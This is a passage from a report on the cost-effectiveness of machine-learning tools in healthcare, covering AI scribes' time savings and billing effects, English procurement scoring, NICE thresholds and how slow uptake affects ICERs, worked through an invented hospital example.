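Computing is also getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for clinical work could be quite different. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

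The exact rate hardly matters for the invented group, which spends £10,000 a year on computing. If that fell to nothing, the ICER would drop only from £14,000 to £13,500. The group would still pay to install and maintain the tool and employ the support staff, and it would have to test each cheaper model before switching. A 13-fold fall in price would save about £9,200 a year, enough to pay for about four weeks of a specialist's time at Wisconsin rates. Cheap computing could also help indirectly, by letting new companies enter the market and undercut the £100,000 licence.

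### What saved time is worth

Sellers often promise to save staff time, and economists usually value each hour at what it costs to employ the person. York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals' time really save money?* gives the example of a technology that costs £25,000 a year and frees 1,500 hours of nurses' time. At £50 an hour, those hours are worth £75,000, so the hospital gains £50,000 if nurses use every freed hour productively. It breaks even if they use a third of the hours productively, and loses £25,000 if they use none.

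Saving staff time saves money only if the hospital then pays for fewer hours. It might book fewer agency shifts, pay less overtime or leave a vacant post unfilled.

Staff can also use the time saved to treat more patients, provided that patients are waiting, rooms and equipment are available, and the minutes add up to a usable block. The benefit is the health those extra patients gain, minus the cost of treating them. An economist who counts this benefit should not also count the nurses' pay for those hours as a saving. Software that takes over some of the reading in breast screening may free large enough blocks of time, because the work comes in long, predictable sessions, whereas two minutes saved by every nurse on a ward are much harder to use.

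An emergency department falls somewhere in between. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that scribes were associated with 73 seconds less documentation per patient, which would add up to about 24 minutes for a doctor who used the scribe with all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift. That would be enough time to see another patient if it came in one block, but it is spread across the 20 patients.

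If saved time shortens unpaid overtime, staff benefit, but the gain doesn't appear in QALYs, the NHS budget or the hospital's accounts. The rest of the saved time may make the day slightly less hurried, which is probably good for staff and patients but almost impossible to measure.

Whether the technology is cost-effective depends partly on how clinicians would use the time it frees. York Health Economics Consortium cites a Health Foundation survey in which 27% of clinicians said they would put one extra hour towards patient care, 17% towards reducing overtime and 13% towards improving the service. If nurses in the example spent 27% of their freed hours on patients, that share would be worth about £20,000, less than the technology costs. If the 13% for improving the service also counted as productive, the total would rise to £30,000 and the technology would pay for itself.

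### How much time AI scribes save

The UCLA trial randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to a control group with no scribe. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

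Yet doctors in both scribe groups improved by nearly three points, relative to doctors without a scribe, on a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions that runs from 10 to 50. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers. If the improvement is real, an evaluation that counts only minutes would miss most of DAX's benefit to doctors.

A second randomised trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, found a larger time saving. Researchers gave 66 doctors and other practitioners access to a scribe in three waves of 22, in random order, so that they could compare people who already had the scribe with people still waiting for it, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation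 time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and that practitioners reported less exhaustion.

A much larger study gives the best picture of how clinicians use the time that scribes save, although it was not randomised. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* summarises its comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five US hospitals. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half a patient more a week. They therefore saved 80 minutes in a five-day week, and the extra visits took up about 15 of those minutes if a visit lasts half an hour. The time they spent on records outside working hours did not fall significantly. Some of the saved time may have gone into answering patients' messages or checking notes, according to Healthcare Dive. The small rise in visits fits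 with *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, in which several clinicians doubted that scribes had helped them see more patients.

The extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician, which covers a $99 subscription but not a $600 one. A hospital also has to pay for the visits out of that revenue. The researchers regard $167 as a conservative lower bound on the financial benefit. More frequent use would probably help, since clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time. Only 32% of users did so, however, and they may have had the most to gain, in which case pushing the others to use it more would achieve less.

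### Do scribes raise billing?

Scribe companies advertise much larger sums. Axios mentions a case study in which a scribe called Suki raised revenue by as much as $1,000 a month per clinician. Dai and colleagues cite a report by a company that sells a scribe, according to which Riverside Health in Virginia billed 11% more units of doctors' work with the scribe and recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that affect insurance payments. The study at UCSF found an increase of about 6% in units and no rise in the share of claims that insurers refused, so insurers were paying for the extra units at the time.

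Insurers and hospitals disagree about the cause. An analysis for Blue Cross Blue Shield, a group of US insurers, linked $663 million of hospital spending over three years to AI coding tools, according to Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*. That is about $11 for each of the 62 million members covered. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated and says that hospital patients have become sicker. Both explanations could be partly true, and neither side is a neutral source on the size of the effect because each has money at stake.

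Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found a shift towards higher-paying visit codes at six health systems that had introduced scribes, and gives fuller documentation as the likely reason. But its data run from 2018 to 2024, when much else changed. Scribes do seem to raise billing somewhat, since the UCSF study had a comparison group and found the same trends in both groups before adoption. It is unknown how much of the increase reflects care that doctors previously gave without charging for it. A randomised trial could measure the increase, but finding out whether the higher codes were justified would also require comparing recordings of visits with the bills.

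### Who pays and who gains in the United States

Dai and colleagues report that US insurers have no way to pay directly for AI scribes, so a hospital has to recover the cost from what it is paid for care. An advisory group at the American Medical Association has been working on billing codes and payment for AI, including scribes. Until such codes exist, a scribe's financial value depends on how the hospital is paid.

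Under fee-for-service, insurers pay for each visit or procedure. A more detailed note can justify a higher rate, and the doctor or hospital receives the extra money. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older people, the government pays each plan a fixed sum per member, plus more if the member's recorded diagnoses indicate poorer health. If a scribe records more diagnoses, the plan gets more money, but the doctors who bought the scribe gain only if their contract gives them a share.

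Original Medicare, the government-run version, pays hospitals a set amount for each discharge based on the diagnosis, so a hospital keeps the savings if an ML tool shortens a stay. If the tool prevents a readmission, however, the insurer saves the payment and the hospital loses the income. Much of any saving from the Wisconsin opioid screener might therefore go to insurers, unless the hospital's contracts reward it for avoiding readmissions.

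With scribes, the payer may lose money. Suppose a scribe costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, and increases a doctor's billing by $3,044 a year, the increase found at UCSF. The hospital gains $644 a year, before the cost of the extra visits. Payers spend about $1,470 more on extra visits and $1,570 more because of higher billing per visit.

If every hospital buys scribes and insurers cut their rates to recover the $1,570, a hospital with scribes is about $930 a year per doctor worse off than before anyone had them, and a hospital without them is $1,570 worse off. Each hospital still does better by buying scribes, but all of them would have more money if none had bought them. Dai and colleagues call this a coding arms race and expect small practices that adopt late to suffer most. They suggest that hospitals ask for contracts that require the seller to return money if insurers cut payments.

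Insurers are already preparing for higher costs. In a survey of actuaries at 27 health plans by the consultancy PwC, nearly 70% named AI documentation and coding tools among their top three reasons for rising costs (DHI, *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue*, 2026). PwC expects the cost of treating the same patient under an employer's plan to rise by 9% in 2027. It attributes more of that rise to labour, supplies and greater use of care than to AI.

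### England's rules on buying for value

Hospitals in England depend less on bills for individual visits, but they face a related problem when they compare tenders, because a low price is easier to verify than a health benefit. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Value based procurement national standard guidance for medical technology* set a standard method for scoring tenders, including those for AI products. Value must count for at least 60% of the score, including at least 10% for social value such as lower carbon emissions, and cost can count for at most 40%. Some regional networks in the chest imaging programme had given price a weight of 50%, which would now exceed the recommended limit.

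The cost in question is the whole life cost, which includes installation, training, energy and maintenance as well as the purchase price. Buyers have to compare all bids over the same period. This should make it harder for a supplier to win with a cheap licence and expensive upkeep. The cheapest bid gets all the points for cost, and the others get points in proportion:

cost points = (lowest whole life cost ÷ this bidder's whole life cost) × weight given to cost

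The method does not put a price on a QALY, so it can favour the wrong tool. Suppose the invented tool, which costs £1.4 million and adds 100 QALYs, competes with one that costs £1 million and adds 70. At £20,000 per QALY, the invented tool is better, with a net monetary benefit of £600,000 against £400,000. But with cost weighted at 40%, it gets 28.6 points for cost and its rival gets 40. Suppose also that patient outcomes carry 20 of the 60 value points, and that assessors, who mark each value question from 0 to 5, give the invented tool a 5 for outcomes and its rival a 4. If points are proportional to marks, the invented tool gains only 4 points there, too few to offset the 11.4-point gap on cost, so it loses unless it also does better on other questions.

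Points for cost also depend on the ratio between bids, not the difference in pounds. A bid of £14,000 against one of £10,000 loses the same 11.4 points as a bid of £1.4 million against one of £1 million. The scoring only compares bids with each other, so a bid can win even if patients would gain more from spending the money on something else. A buyer should first check that the net monetary benefit is above zero compared with current care.

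The guidance is stronger on what happens after the purchase. It says a faster diagnosis helps patients only if somebody acts on the result, and it asks buyers to agree a baseline with the supplier before the tool goes live. Buyers can ask suppliers how they will measure the promised benefits, including "released capacity", the guidance's term for freed staff time, theatre time or beds. If the benefits fall short, both need a way to work out how far the product is responsible. In the invented example, that would mean recording how many flags the tool raises and how many of them clinicians act on, because a supplier can reasonably be held to the number of flags but has much less control over what clinicians do with them.

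## What a cost-effectiveness threshold measures and which one applies

The calculations so far have valued a QALY at £20,000, which gives the invented tool a net monetary benefit of £600,000. That benefit rises to £1.1 million at £25,000 per QALY and falls to −£100,000 at £13,000. Economists and public bodies in England use all three thresholds, partly because they disagree about what a threshold should measure.

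### Health forgone and willingness to pay

If a health service has a fixed budget, the money for a new tool has to come from other care. A clinic opens one day fewer a week, or a waiting list grows, and some patients lose health as a result. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost. On this view, the threshold is what the service currently spends to produce one more QALY. If the service buys a tool that costs more than that per QALY, patients overall lose more health than they gain.

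A threshold can also mean the most that society is willing to pay for a QALY. Researchers estimate this by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death or illness, or by looking at the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. The UK Treasury's guidance on public spending has put the figure at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices.

The two figures would match if governments raised health budgets until one more QALY cost as much as people were willing to pay for it. A large gap between them is a good argument for a bigger budget, but not for paying £70,000 per QALY out of the existing one. Suppose the NHS spends £4 million on a tool that adds 100 QALYs, or £40,000 each. That is less than the £70,000 at which taxpayers might value a QALY, but if the money comes from services that produce a QALY for £20,000, other patients lose 200 QALYs.

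NICE's manual defines the highest acceptable ICER by the care that a new technology displaces. According to Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, NICE's long-standing range of £20,000 to £30,000 emerged from deliberation in its early years, when there was little evidence on the subject, rather than from measuring the displaced care.

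### The York estimate

In 2015 a team led by Karl Claxton at the University of York published the best-known estimate of what the NHS spends to produce one more QALY. The team used data on what 152 local areas spent on each group of diseases, such as cancer or heart disease, and how many people died of them. They first estimated how an area divides extra money among the disease groups, then how many deaths the extra spending prevents. They converted the avoided deaths into years of life and then into QALYs, adding an estimate of the improvement in quality of life. Dividing the extra spending by the extra QALYs gave about £13,000 per QALY.

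A simple comparison between areas would be misleading. The NHS gives more money to areas with sicker populations, where more people die, so spending could appear to do no good. The researchers adjusted for need and used characteristics of an area that affect its spending but should not otherwise affect deaths. Some later studies use quirks in the funding formula.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues write that the estimates have "converged remarkably" well below £20,000. That is a generous description. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a critique of how other researchers have used these estimates, gives a range of about £6,000 to £13,000 for studies from the same research group. It also notes that the Department of Health and Social Care uses £15,000 when it assesses the effects of its own policies. The invented tool comes out very differently depending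 on the figure:

| Cost of one more QALY elsewhere | Source of the figure | QALYs that £1.4 million would produce elsewhere | Net monetary benefit of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | lowest York estimate | 233 | −£800,000 |
| £13,000 | 2015 York estimate | 108 | −£100,000 |
| £15,000 | health department's assessments | 93 | £100,000 |
| £20,000 | lower end of NICE's old range | 70 | £600,000 |
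| £25,000 | lower end of NICE's new range | 56 | £1,100,000 |

### How much weight the estimate can bear

The biggest weakness of the York method is probably that deaths are a poor guide to quality of life. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that taking £1 billion a year from other NHS care would cause about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. That is about 27 QALYs per death, more than most of the people who died would have gained by surviving. Much of the loss must therefore be worse health among people who stay alive, which researchers have to infer because death records don't show it.

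The critique also objects that the method assumes the NHS would cut services of average past productivity, when managers might cut the least valuable ones first. If they did, patients would lose less health and the right threshold would be higher. But managers may also cut whatever is easiest to cut, such as a vacant post, however much patients need it.

Which threshold applies also depends on what else the money could realistically buy. Bangor University (2026) cites research from York estimating that £3 billion spent on prevention would produce about 618,000 QALYs, around three times as many as the same sum spent on treatment. That is about £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment. A health service that could move the money into prevention should judge a new tool against the lower figure.

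These are reasons for caution about the £13,000 threshold, but the evidence for it is still better than the evidence for £20,000. The choice between them doesn't change whether a tool like CaRi-Heart counts as cost-effective, if its modelled ICER of £1,371 to £3,244 is about right. The invented tool, at £14,000 per QALY, is too close to £13,000 to say whether it is cost-effective.

### Thresholds in other countries

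No government body sets a threshold in the United States, and federal law bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY cut-off to decide what it covers. A private non-profit, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, judges prices against a range of $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY. It shares the abbreviation ICER with the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. Insurers can use its reports in negotiations but don't have to follow them.

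Opportunity cost works differently in the United States because insurers can raise premiums when spending goes up, and some people then drop their insurance and go without care. In 2021 the economist David Vanness and colleagues estimated that the United States loses one QALY this way for about every $104,000 of extra spending. A tool that costs $60,000 per QALY could therefore improve overall health in the United States but would probably reduce it in England at the equivalent price.

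The Netherlands has used reference values of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per QALY, with the higher ones for more severe diseases. Thailand has used a single figure of 160,000 baht, or less than £4,000.

Many other countries relied for years on thresholds based on multiples of national income per person. In 2001 a commission of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed comparing the cost of a year of healthy life with that income. Analysts came to call a treatment very cost-effective if a year of healthy life cost less than the country's income per person, and cost-effective if it cost less than three times that amount. The rule was popular because income per person was easy to look up.

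However, income per person doesn't measure what a health service would have to give up to fund a treatment. In the UK it is a little over £40,000, so treatments costing up to about £120,000 per QALY would pass, roughly nine times the York estimate. In poorer countries, which spend a smaller share of their income on health, the limit could be even further from what the health service could afford. Almost everything passed, so the rule was little help in choosing between treatments. By 2016, WHO economists were advising against using the rule as the only basis for decisions.

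### England's higher range

On 1 December 2025 the UK government announced that NICE would raise its cost-effectiveness threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, as part of a trade deal that spares British drug exports from US tariffs. The health minister Ahmed (2026) confirmed in *Medical Treatments* on 16 April that technology appraisals were using the new range. NICE will not apply it to past decisions, but companies can ask for a new appraisal if they have significant new evidence.

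The government wanted the higher threshold to attract investment and give patients access to more new medicines. NICE (2025) already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated and expected the change to add three to five a year. Its chief executive, Jonathan Benger, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry that under the old range NICE would very probably have had to reject givinostat, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. He could not say how much the rise would cost.

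*Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?* (Andrews and Macaulay) reports that 42% of appraisals ended in a recommendation in the first three months after the thresholds rose, against 33% in 2025. The numbers are small, and NICE had put some borderline appraisals on hold until it could use the new range, which would raise the share recommended in those months. The drug industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, according to *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026). Neither the recommendation rate nor the trade body's estimate takes account of patients who lose care because the money went elsewhere.

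Opponents also expect companies to charge more for products the NHS would have bought anyway. For the invented tool, the highest justified licence price is £11 per admission at £20,000 per QALY and £16 at £25,000. A seller that could charge the maximum would collect an extra £500,000 over five years, and patients would gain the same 100 QALYs.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues argue that a threshold based on opportunity cost need not rise with prices, contrary to some supporters' claim that the range had to rise simply because prices had. If the NHS is short of money, it may already have cut its least useful services, so patients would lose more health from any further cut. The right threshold could then stay the same or fall while prices rise.

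The dispute is partly about where the money comes from. Francis Ruiz, a policy adviser quoted by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM, 2025), thought the deal could be good for the UK if the government provided extra funding. But Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust argued in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* that the NHS would get less health for its money even then. New money would protect existing services, but if those services can produce a QALY for £15,000, spending the new money on them would improve health more than buying QALYs at £30,000.

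The most alarming estimate of the harm comes from *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, in which Cross, Claxton and Hill calculate that the deal will cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and cause about 229,000 excess deaths. These figures cover the whole deal, including a promise to at least double spending on new medicines as a share of the economy, so they don't isolate the effect of the higher threshold. They also leave out the health patients will gain from the extra medicines.

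The critique of their work makes the second point by applying the same method to the recent pay rises for resident doctors, which gives an estimate of 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. I don't think this shows the method is wrong, since a pay rise funded from a fixed budget also displaces care.

 It does show that nobody can judge a spending decision by counting only the losses.

### Should every technology face the same threshold?

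Most ML tools go through NICE's HealthTech programme, where the new range does not apply. NICE proposed using the range for all its guidance, including guidance on digital products, but has left the decision to the government. On 23 April 2026 the health minister Merron said in *Medical Treatments* (2026) that the government was still "actively considering" the question. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the power ministers took in March to set NICE's threshold covers only technology appraisals and the separate programme for very rare diseases.

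A few ML tools will still be assessed against the higher range. Under the National HealthTech Access Programme, NICE puts a small selection of devices and digital tools through technology appraisal, and the NHS must then fund those NICE recommends (Digital Health, *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme*, 2026). AI software that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer is already going through this process. Two equally good tools can therefore face different thresholds if NICE assesses them in different programmes.

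*NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the research organisation OHE, argues that one threshold should apply to all technologies, including digital ones. Suppose NICE used different thresholds and approved a medicine at £24,000 per QALY but turned down an ML tool at £22,000. For £2.64 million, the NHS would get 110 QALYs from the medicine when it could have had 120 from the tool. Patients who lose other care to fund the purchase are no better off if the money goes to a medicine rather than a tool.

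This is a good argument for using the same figure everywhere, but not for any particular figure. If existing services produce a QALY for £15,000, the £2.64 million would yield 176 QALYs there, and the NHS should buy neither product. Raising the HealthTech range to match the range for medicines would remove the inconsistency, but it would let through more tools that reduce health overall. Lowering the range for medicines would also remove it, but the trade deal rules that out.

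One organisation told NICE (2026) that uncertainty might lead companies to delay submissions or withdraw from the HealthTech programme while they wait for a decision.

### Small gains for very many patients

An ML tool may be used on every patient admitted to a hospital, so its average benefit per patient can be tiny. At £14 per admission, the invented tool has to add about 9.4 hours of full health per admission to meet a threshold of £13,000 per QALY, 6.1 hours to meet £20,000 and 4.9 hours to meet £25,000. The assumed gain is just under nine hours, so the tool meets the two higher thresholds but not the lowest. Trials can hardly measure an average gain this small, so the choice of threshold may determine whether the tool counts as cost-effective before anyone has good evidence of its benefit.

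A QALY total also doesn't show who benefits. Many people would object to giving most patients a benefit too small to notice by closing a service that keeps a few others alive. This objection doesn't apply to the invented tool, which benefits 20 patients a year, but it could apply to software that slightly shortens everybody's wait for a result. An evaluation should therefore report how many patients benefit and by how much, as well as the average benefit.

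In technology appraisals, NICE gives extra weight to severe disease by multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. With the larger weight, a threshold of £25,000 is equivalent to £42,500 per unweighted QALY. It would probably be hard for a tool used on all admissions to qualify for the extra weight, because it covers patients with every degree of illness.

### Results without a threshold

The Wisconsin study of the opioid screener reported a cost per readmission avoided, for which no accepted threshold exists. Its researchers compared the result with the average cost of a readmission, $16,300. That comparison shows whether the screener saves money, but a tool can be worth buying even if it doesn't. To allow for health, an economist needs one more number:

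highest justified cost per readmission avoided = saving per readmission + (QALYs lost per readmission × threshold)

At $29,600 per readmission avoided, which includes the whole start-up cost, and a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, each avoided readmission would have to prevent a loss of 0.133 QALY, or about seven weeks of full health. Some readmissions probably do reflect a loss that large, but others are care that a sick patient needs, and avoiding them could do harm.

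It is easy to compare such results with the wrong threshold. In the UK government's diabetes example, each extra case found cost £30,000, which is also the top of NICE's old range for the cost of a QALY. But the £30,000 is the cost of a diagnosis. Before counting treatment, the cost per QALY is £60,000 if finding a case early adds half a QALY, and £15,000 if it adds two. Some results, such as a three-point improvement in doctors' burnout scores, have no agreed conversion to QALYs.

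### A good ICER and an unaffordable first year

The usual calculation assumes that each pound displaces care of the same value, no matter when a hospital spends it. That assumption can fail when a large bill falls in a single year, as with the hypothetical group's £600,000.

Suppose the group can find the £200,000 it needs in each later year by trimming services that produce a QALY for £20,000. But to raise the first £600,000 at short notice, it has to close a service that produces a QALY for £8,000. Patients lose 75 QALYs in the first year and 40 over the next four, 115 in total. The tool adds only 100, so buying it reduces total health even though its ICER is well below £20,000.

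The same problem can arise nationally. At £14 per admission, a tool used for 10 million admissions a year would cost £140 million. The York estimates apply to small changes in budgets, and to pay a bill of that size the NHS might have to cut more valuable care than it would for a small one.

Spreading the cost can help. If the group could pay in equal, interest-free instalments, it would need £280,000 a year. But a supplier can spread only its own charges, and the group has to pay its staff for the installation work as they do it. A central grant, like the £21 million for chest imaging, removes the first-year problem for the hospital, though the health service still has to fund the grant.

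Local rules can also discourage long-term investment. Benger told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that NHS business cases often require a fairly quick return on investment, which makes it hard to argue for spending that pays off in ten or twenty years.

If NICE recommends a tool through technology appraisal, the NHS has to fund it within three months. Benger acknowledged that this does not always happen, even with medicines. The requirement may get a tool to patients sooner, but it doesn't add to a hospital's budget, so managers still have to decide which service to take the money from.

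## When benefits build up over years

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the invented tool adds its full 20 QALYs a year from the day it goes live. Few tools reach their full effect that quickly. Staff take time to learn what a flag means and whether to trust it. Some patients benefit only years later, as when software finds a small cancer on a scan. The tool may also improve if its supplier retrains it on more data.

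Of these delays, slow uptake by staff raises the ICER the most. The group pays the full running cost while patients gain little, and patients do not regain the lost health later. When a benefit arrives late, patients still get all of it, and only discounting reduces its value. Suppose the invented tool works fully for five years, but each QALY arrives ten years after the flag. With discounting at 3.5% a year, the ICER rises from about £14,300 to £20,100. If patients benefit at once but staff reach full use only in the fifth year, it rises to £29,600. Improvement in the tool lowers the ICER, because the hospital starts with some benefit and later gets more.

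### The tool's life and the patients' lives

An economist has to decide how many years of the tool's use to count, and separately how long to follow the patients it affects. A hospital might use scan-reading software for five years, while the patients it helps benefit for thirty. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* models people with diabetes over 35 yearly cycles. Compared with no screening, the software adds $180 in costs and 0.16 QALY per person. A one-year model would miss most of that gain, because diabetic eye disease usually takes years to cause blindness.

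*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Support in Computed Tomography-Based Lung Cancer Screening* evaluates the use of AI on the first screening scan and models the effects on patients over 20 years. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* criticises it for holding the software's accuracy constant for the whole period, but that would be a serious problem only if someone used the result to justify 20 years of repeat scans. A bigger problem for a buyer is that the main analysis sets the price of the software at zero, so it can't show how long a hospital must keep the tool to recover its costs.

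*Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a South Korean evaluation of an intensive care tool, has the opposite problem. It models members of the general population from age 19 until death and adds a cost of about $890 each time one of them enters intensive care. Someone admitted at 75 would need the tool 56 years after the model begins. The evaluation found an extra lifetime cost of about $0.46 per person, averaged over everyone in the starting population. That result applies to a permanent national policy in which the tool or an equally priced successor is always available. It doesn't show whether a five-year contract is worthwhile for a hospital.

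A hospital evaluating a machine-learning tool should choose a realistic number of years of use, include every patient who comes into contact with the tool in those years, and follow them until the tool's effects on their health end.

### Adding up the years

With that settled, the net monetary benefit of the whole project is:

total net monetary benefit = sum over years t = 1 to T of (λ × Q_t − C_t) ÷ (1 + r)^(t − 1)

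T is the number of years the hospital uses the tool. Q_t is the number of QALYs gained by patients on whom the hospital uses the tool in year t. If any of those QALYs arrive later, the economist discounts them back to year t. The threshold, λ, converts QALYs into money. C_t is the extra cost in year t, including the start-up cost in year one. The discount rate is r, and the exponent is t − 1 so that the first year is not discounted.

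Suppose the invented tool has no effect in the first year, 25% of its full effect in the second, 50% in the third, 75% in the fourth and 100% from the fifth year on. The yearly gains are 0, 5, 10 and 15 QALYs in the first four years, then 20 a year. At £20,000 per QALY, the group is £600,000 worse off in the first year and £100,000 worse off in the second. It breaks even in the third year, then gains £100,000 in the fourth and £200,000 in each later year.

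| Years of use | Total cost | QALYs | ICER | ICER, discounted at 3.5% | Net monetary benefit, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £600,000 | 0 | none | none | −£600,000 |
| 3 | £1,000,000 | 15 | £66,700 | £69,200 | −£700,000 |
| 5 | £1,400,000 | 50 | £28,000 | £29,600 | −£400,000 |
| 7 | £1,800,000 | 90 | £20,000 | £21,300 | £0 |
| 10 | £2,400,000 | 150 | £16,000 | £17,100 | £600,000 |

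If the tool had its full effect from the first day, five years of use would cost £14,000 per QALY. The slow start loses 50 QALYs and doubles the cost per QALY. Discounting raises it slightly further, because the group spends much of the money before patients gain most of the health. This increase is small compared with the difference between five years of use and ten.

### Judging a tool after one year

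After a one-year pilot, the group would have spent £600,000 without improving anyone's health. Managers would probably cancel the tool, which in this example would be a mistake, because the next nine years would cost £1.8 million and produce health worth £3 million. The £600,000 will have been spent either way, so cancelling would give up a net benefit of £1.2 million.

*Sepsis electronic surveillance and clinical outcomes* describes a real case with a much shorter delay, although the alert it studied used fixed rules rather than machine learning. In the alert's first two months, the risk of death among patients admitted with sepsis showed no clear change. The estimate was 26% higher than before, but the confidence interval ran from 36% lower to 147% higher. Over the next six months, the risk was 36% lower than before the alert. This was a before-and-after comparison with few patients, so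 the alert may not explain the whole reduction, but a review at two months would have found no clear evidence of a benefit.

After a year, a tool whose benefits build slowly can look the same as a useless one. Any failed tool can be defended by saying that its benefits will come later, and a longer time horizon alone can't distinguish the two. A one-year pilot can still measure earlier steps, such as whether the tool flags the right patients and whether clinicians respond to more of its flags in the twelfth month than in the third. It should rarely be used to estimate an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER). Many published evaluations cover a year or less, which is probably too short for any tool that changes how a ward works.

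### How long will the tool last?

Sellers, by contrast, have an incentive to assume that a tool will last longer. Once staff use the invented tool fully, each further year adds 20 QALYs for £200,000, or £10,000 per QALY. A longer assumed life therefore lowers the average cost per QALY. Over 20 years, the ICER is about £12,600, less than half the five-year figure for the same tool.

Few hospitals can count on using the same tool for 20 years. The supplier can go bankrupt, a new record system can cut off the tool's data, or a better product can appear. If the group has to replace the tool and pay another £400,000 in year six, the undiscounted ten-year ICER rises from £16,000 to about £18,700. With discounting, it is about £19,900, barely under the threshold.

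Even this assumes that the experience staff gained with the old tool carries over to the new one. If they have to start again from nothing, the ten years yield only 100 QALYs and the ICER returns to £28,000. A replacement that keeps the same alerts and ward routine could be worth much more than one that is slightly more accurate but unfamiliar.

A hospital can also replace a tool too early. Suppose the group's tool still flags 80% of deteriorating patients, and a new one would flag 90%. Even if staff adjusted immediately, switching would add only 2.5 QALYs a year, or 12.5 over five years, worth £250,000. That wouldn't justify a second start-up cost of £400,000.

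Economists have to use their judgment in choosing a time horizon. The length of the contract is a sensible starting point, with longer lifetimes for the tool as alternatives that the seller has to defend. Reporting the year in which the tool breaks even also helps, because managers can then decide for themselves whether it will last that long. For the invented group, the tool breaks even in the seventh year without discounting and the eighth with it.

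### How quickly clinicians take up a tool

The best published uptake curves are for AI scribes, which need little coordination between staff. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports that one scribe's share of outpatient visits rose from 2.7% in September 2024 to 31.6% in November 2025, then fell to 30.6% in December. Decision support can spread quickly too. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that the share of visits using a tool based on generative AI rose from 4% to 47% in eight months at 16 Kenyan clinics.

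Some people may not use a tool even when everyone gets access at once. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee gave more than 2,400 people access to an ambient scribe on the same day. Three months later, about half of them had tried it, it was contributing to 20% of visit notes, and the number of active users was levelling off.

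Clinicians who never start using a tool may limit uptake more than those who give it up. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that about a year after an AI scribe was launched in a network of emergency departments, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users and only 20 had dropped out. The other 192, or 46%, apparently never took it up. It would be optimistic to assume that they will start using it in another year.

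Uptake can be faster. The Cleveland Clinic in Ohio brought about 80% of its outpatient clinicians onto a scribe within four months. After a year, established users were using it in 70% of visits, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, which presents the project as a partnership with industry. "Established" means at least 50 uses, so the 70% leaves out clinicians who tried the scribe a few times and went back to typing.

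All of these increases are faster than the four-year increase in the invented example. The benefits of a tool for deteriorating patients will probably build up more slowly than those of a scribe, because the tool is useful only once nurses and doctors agree on who responds. It may also take longer to reach the ward, given the delays that Ramsay and colleagues found in the English chest imaging programme.

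The level at which uptake stops can matter more than how fast it rises. In the invented example, "full effect" already allows for clinicians ignoring half the flags. If uptake stalled at half the level needed for full effect, the tool would add 10 QALYs a year from the third year on. Ten years of use would yield 85 QALYs at £28,200 each, and the ICER would never fall below £20,000, however long the tool was used.

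### Do static models flatter learning systems or undersell them?

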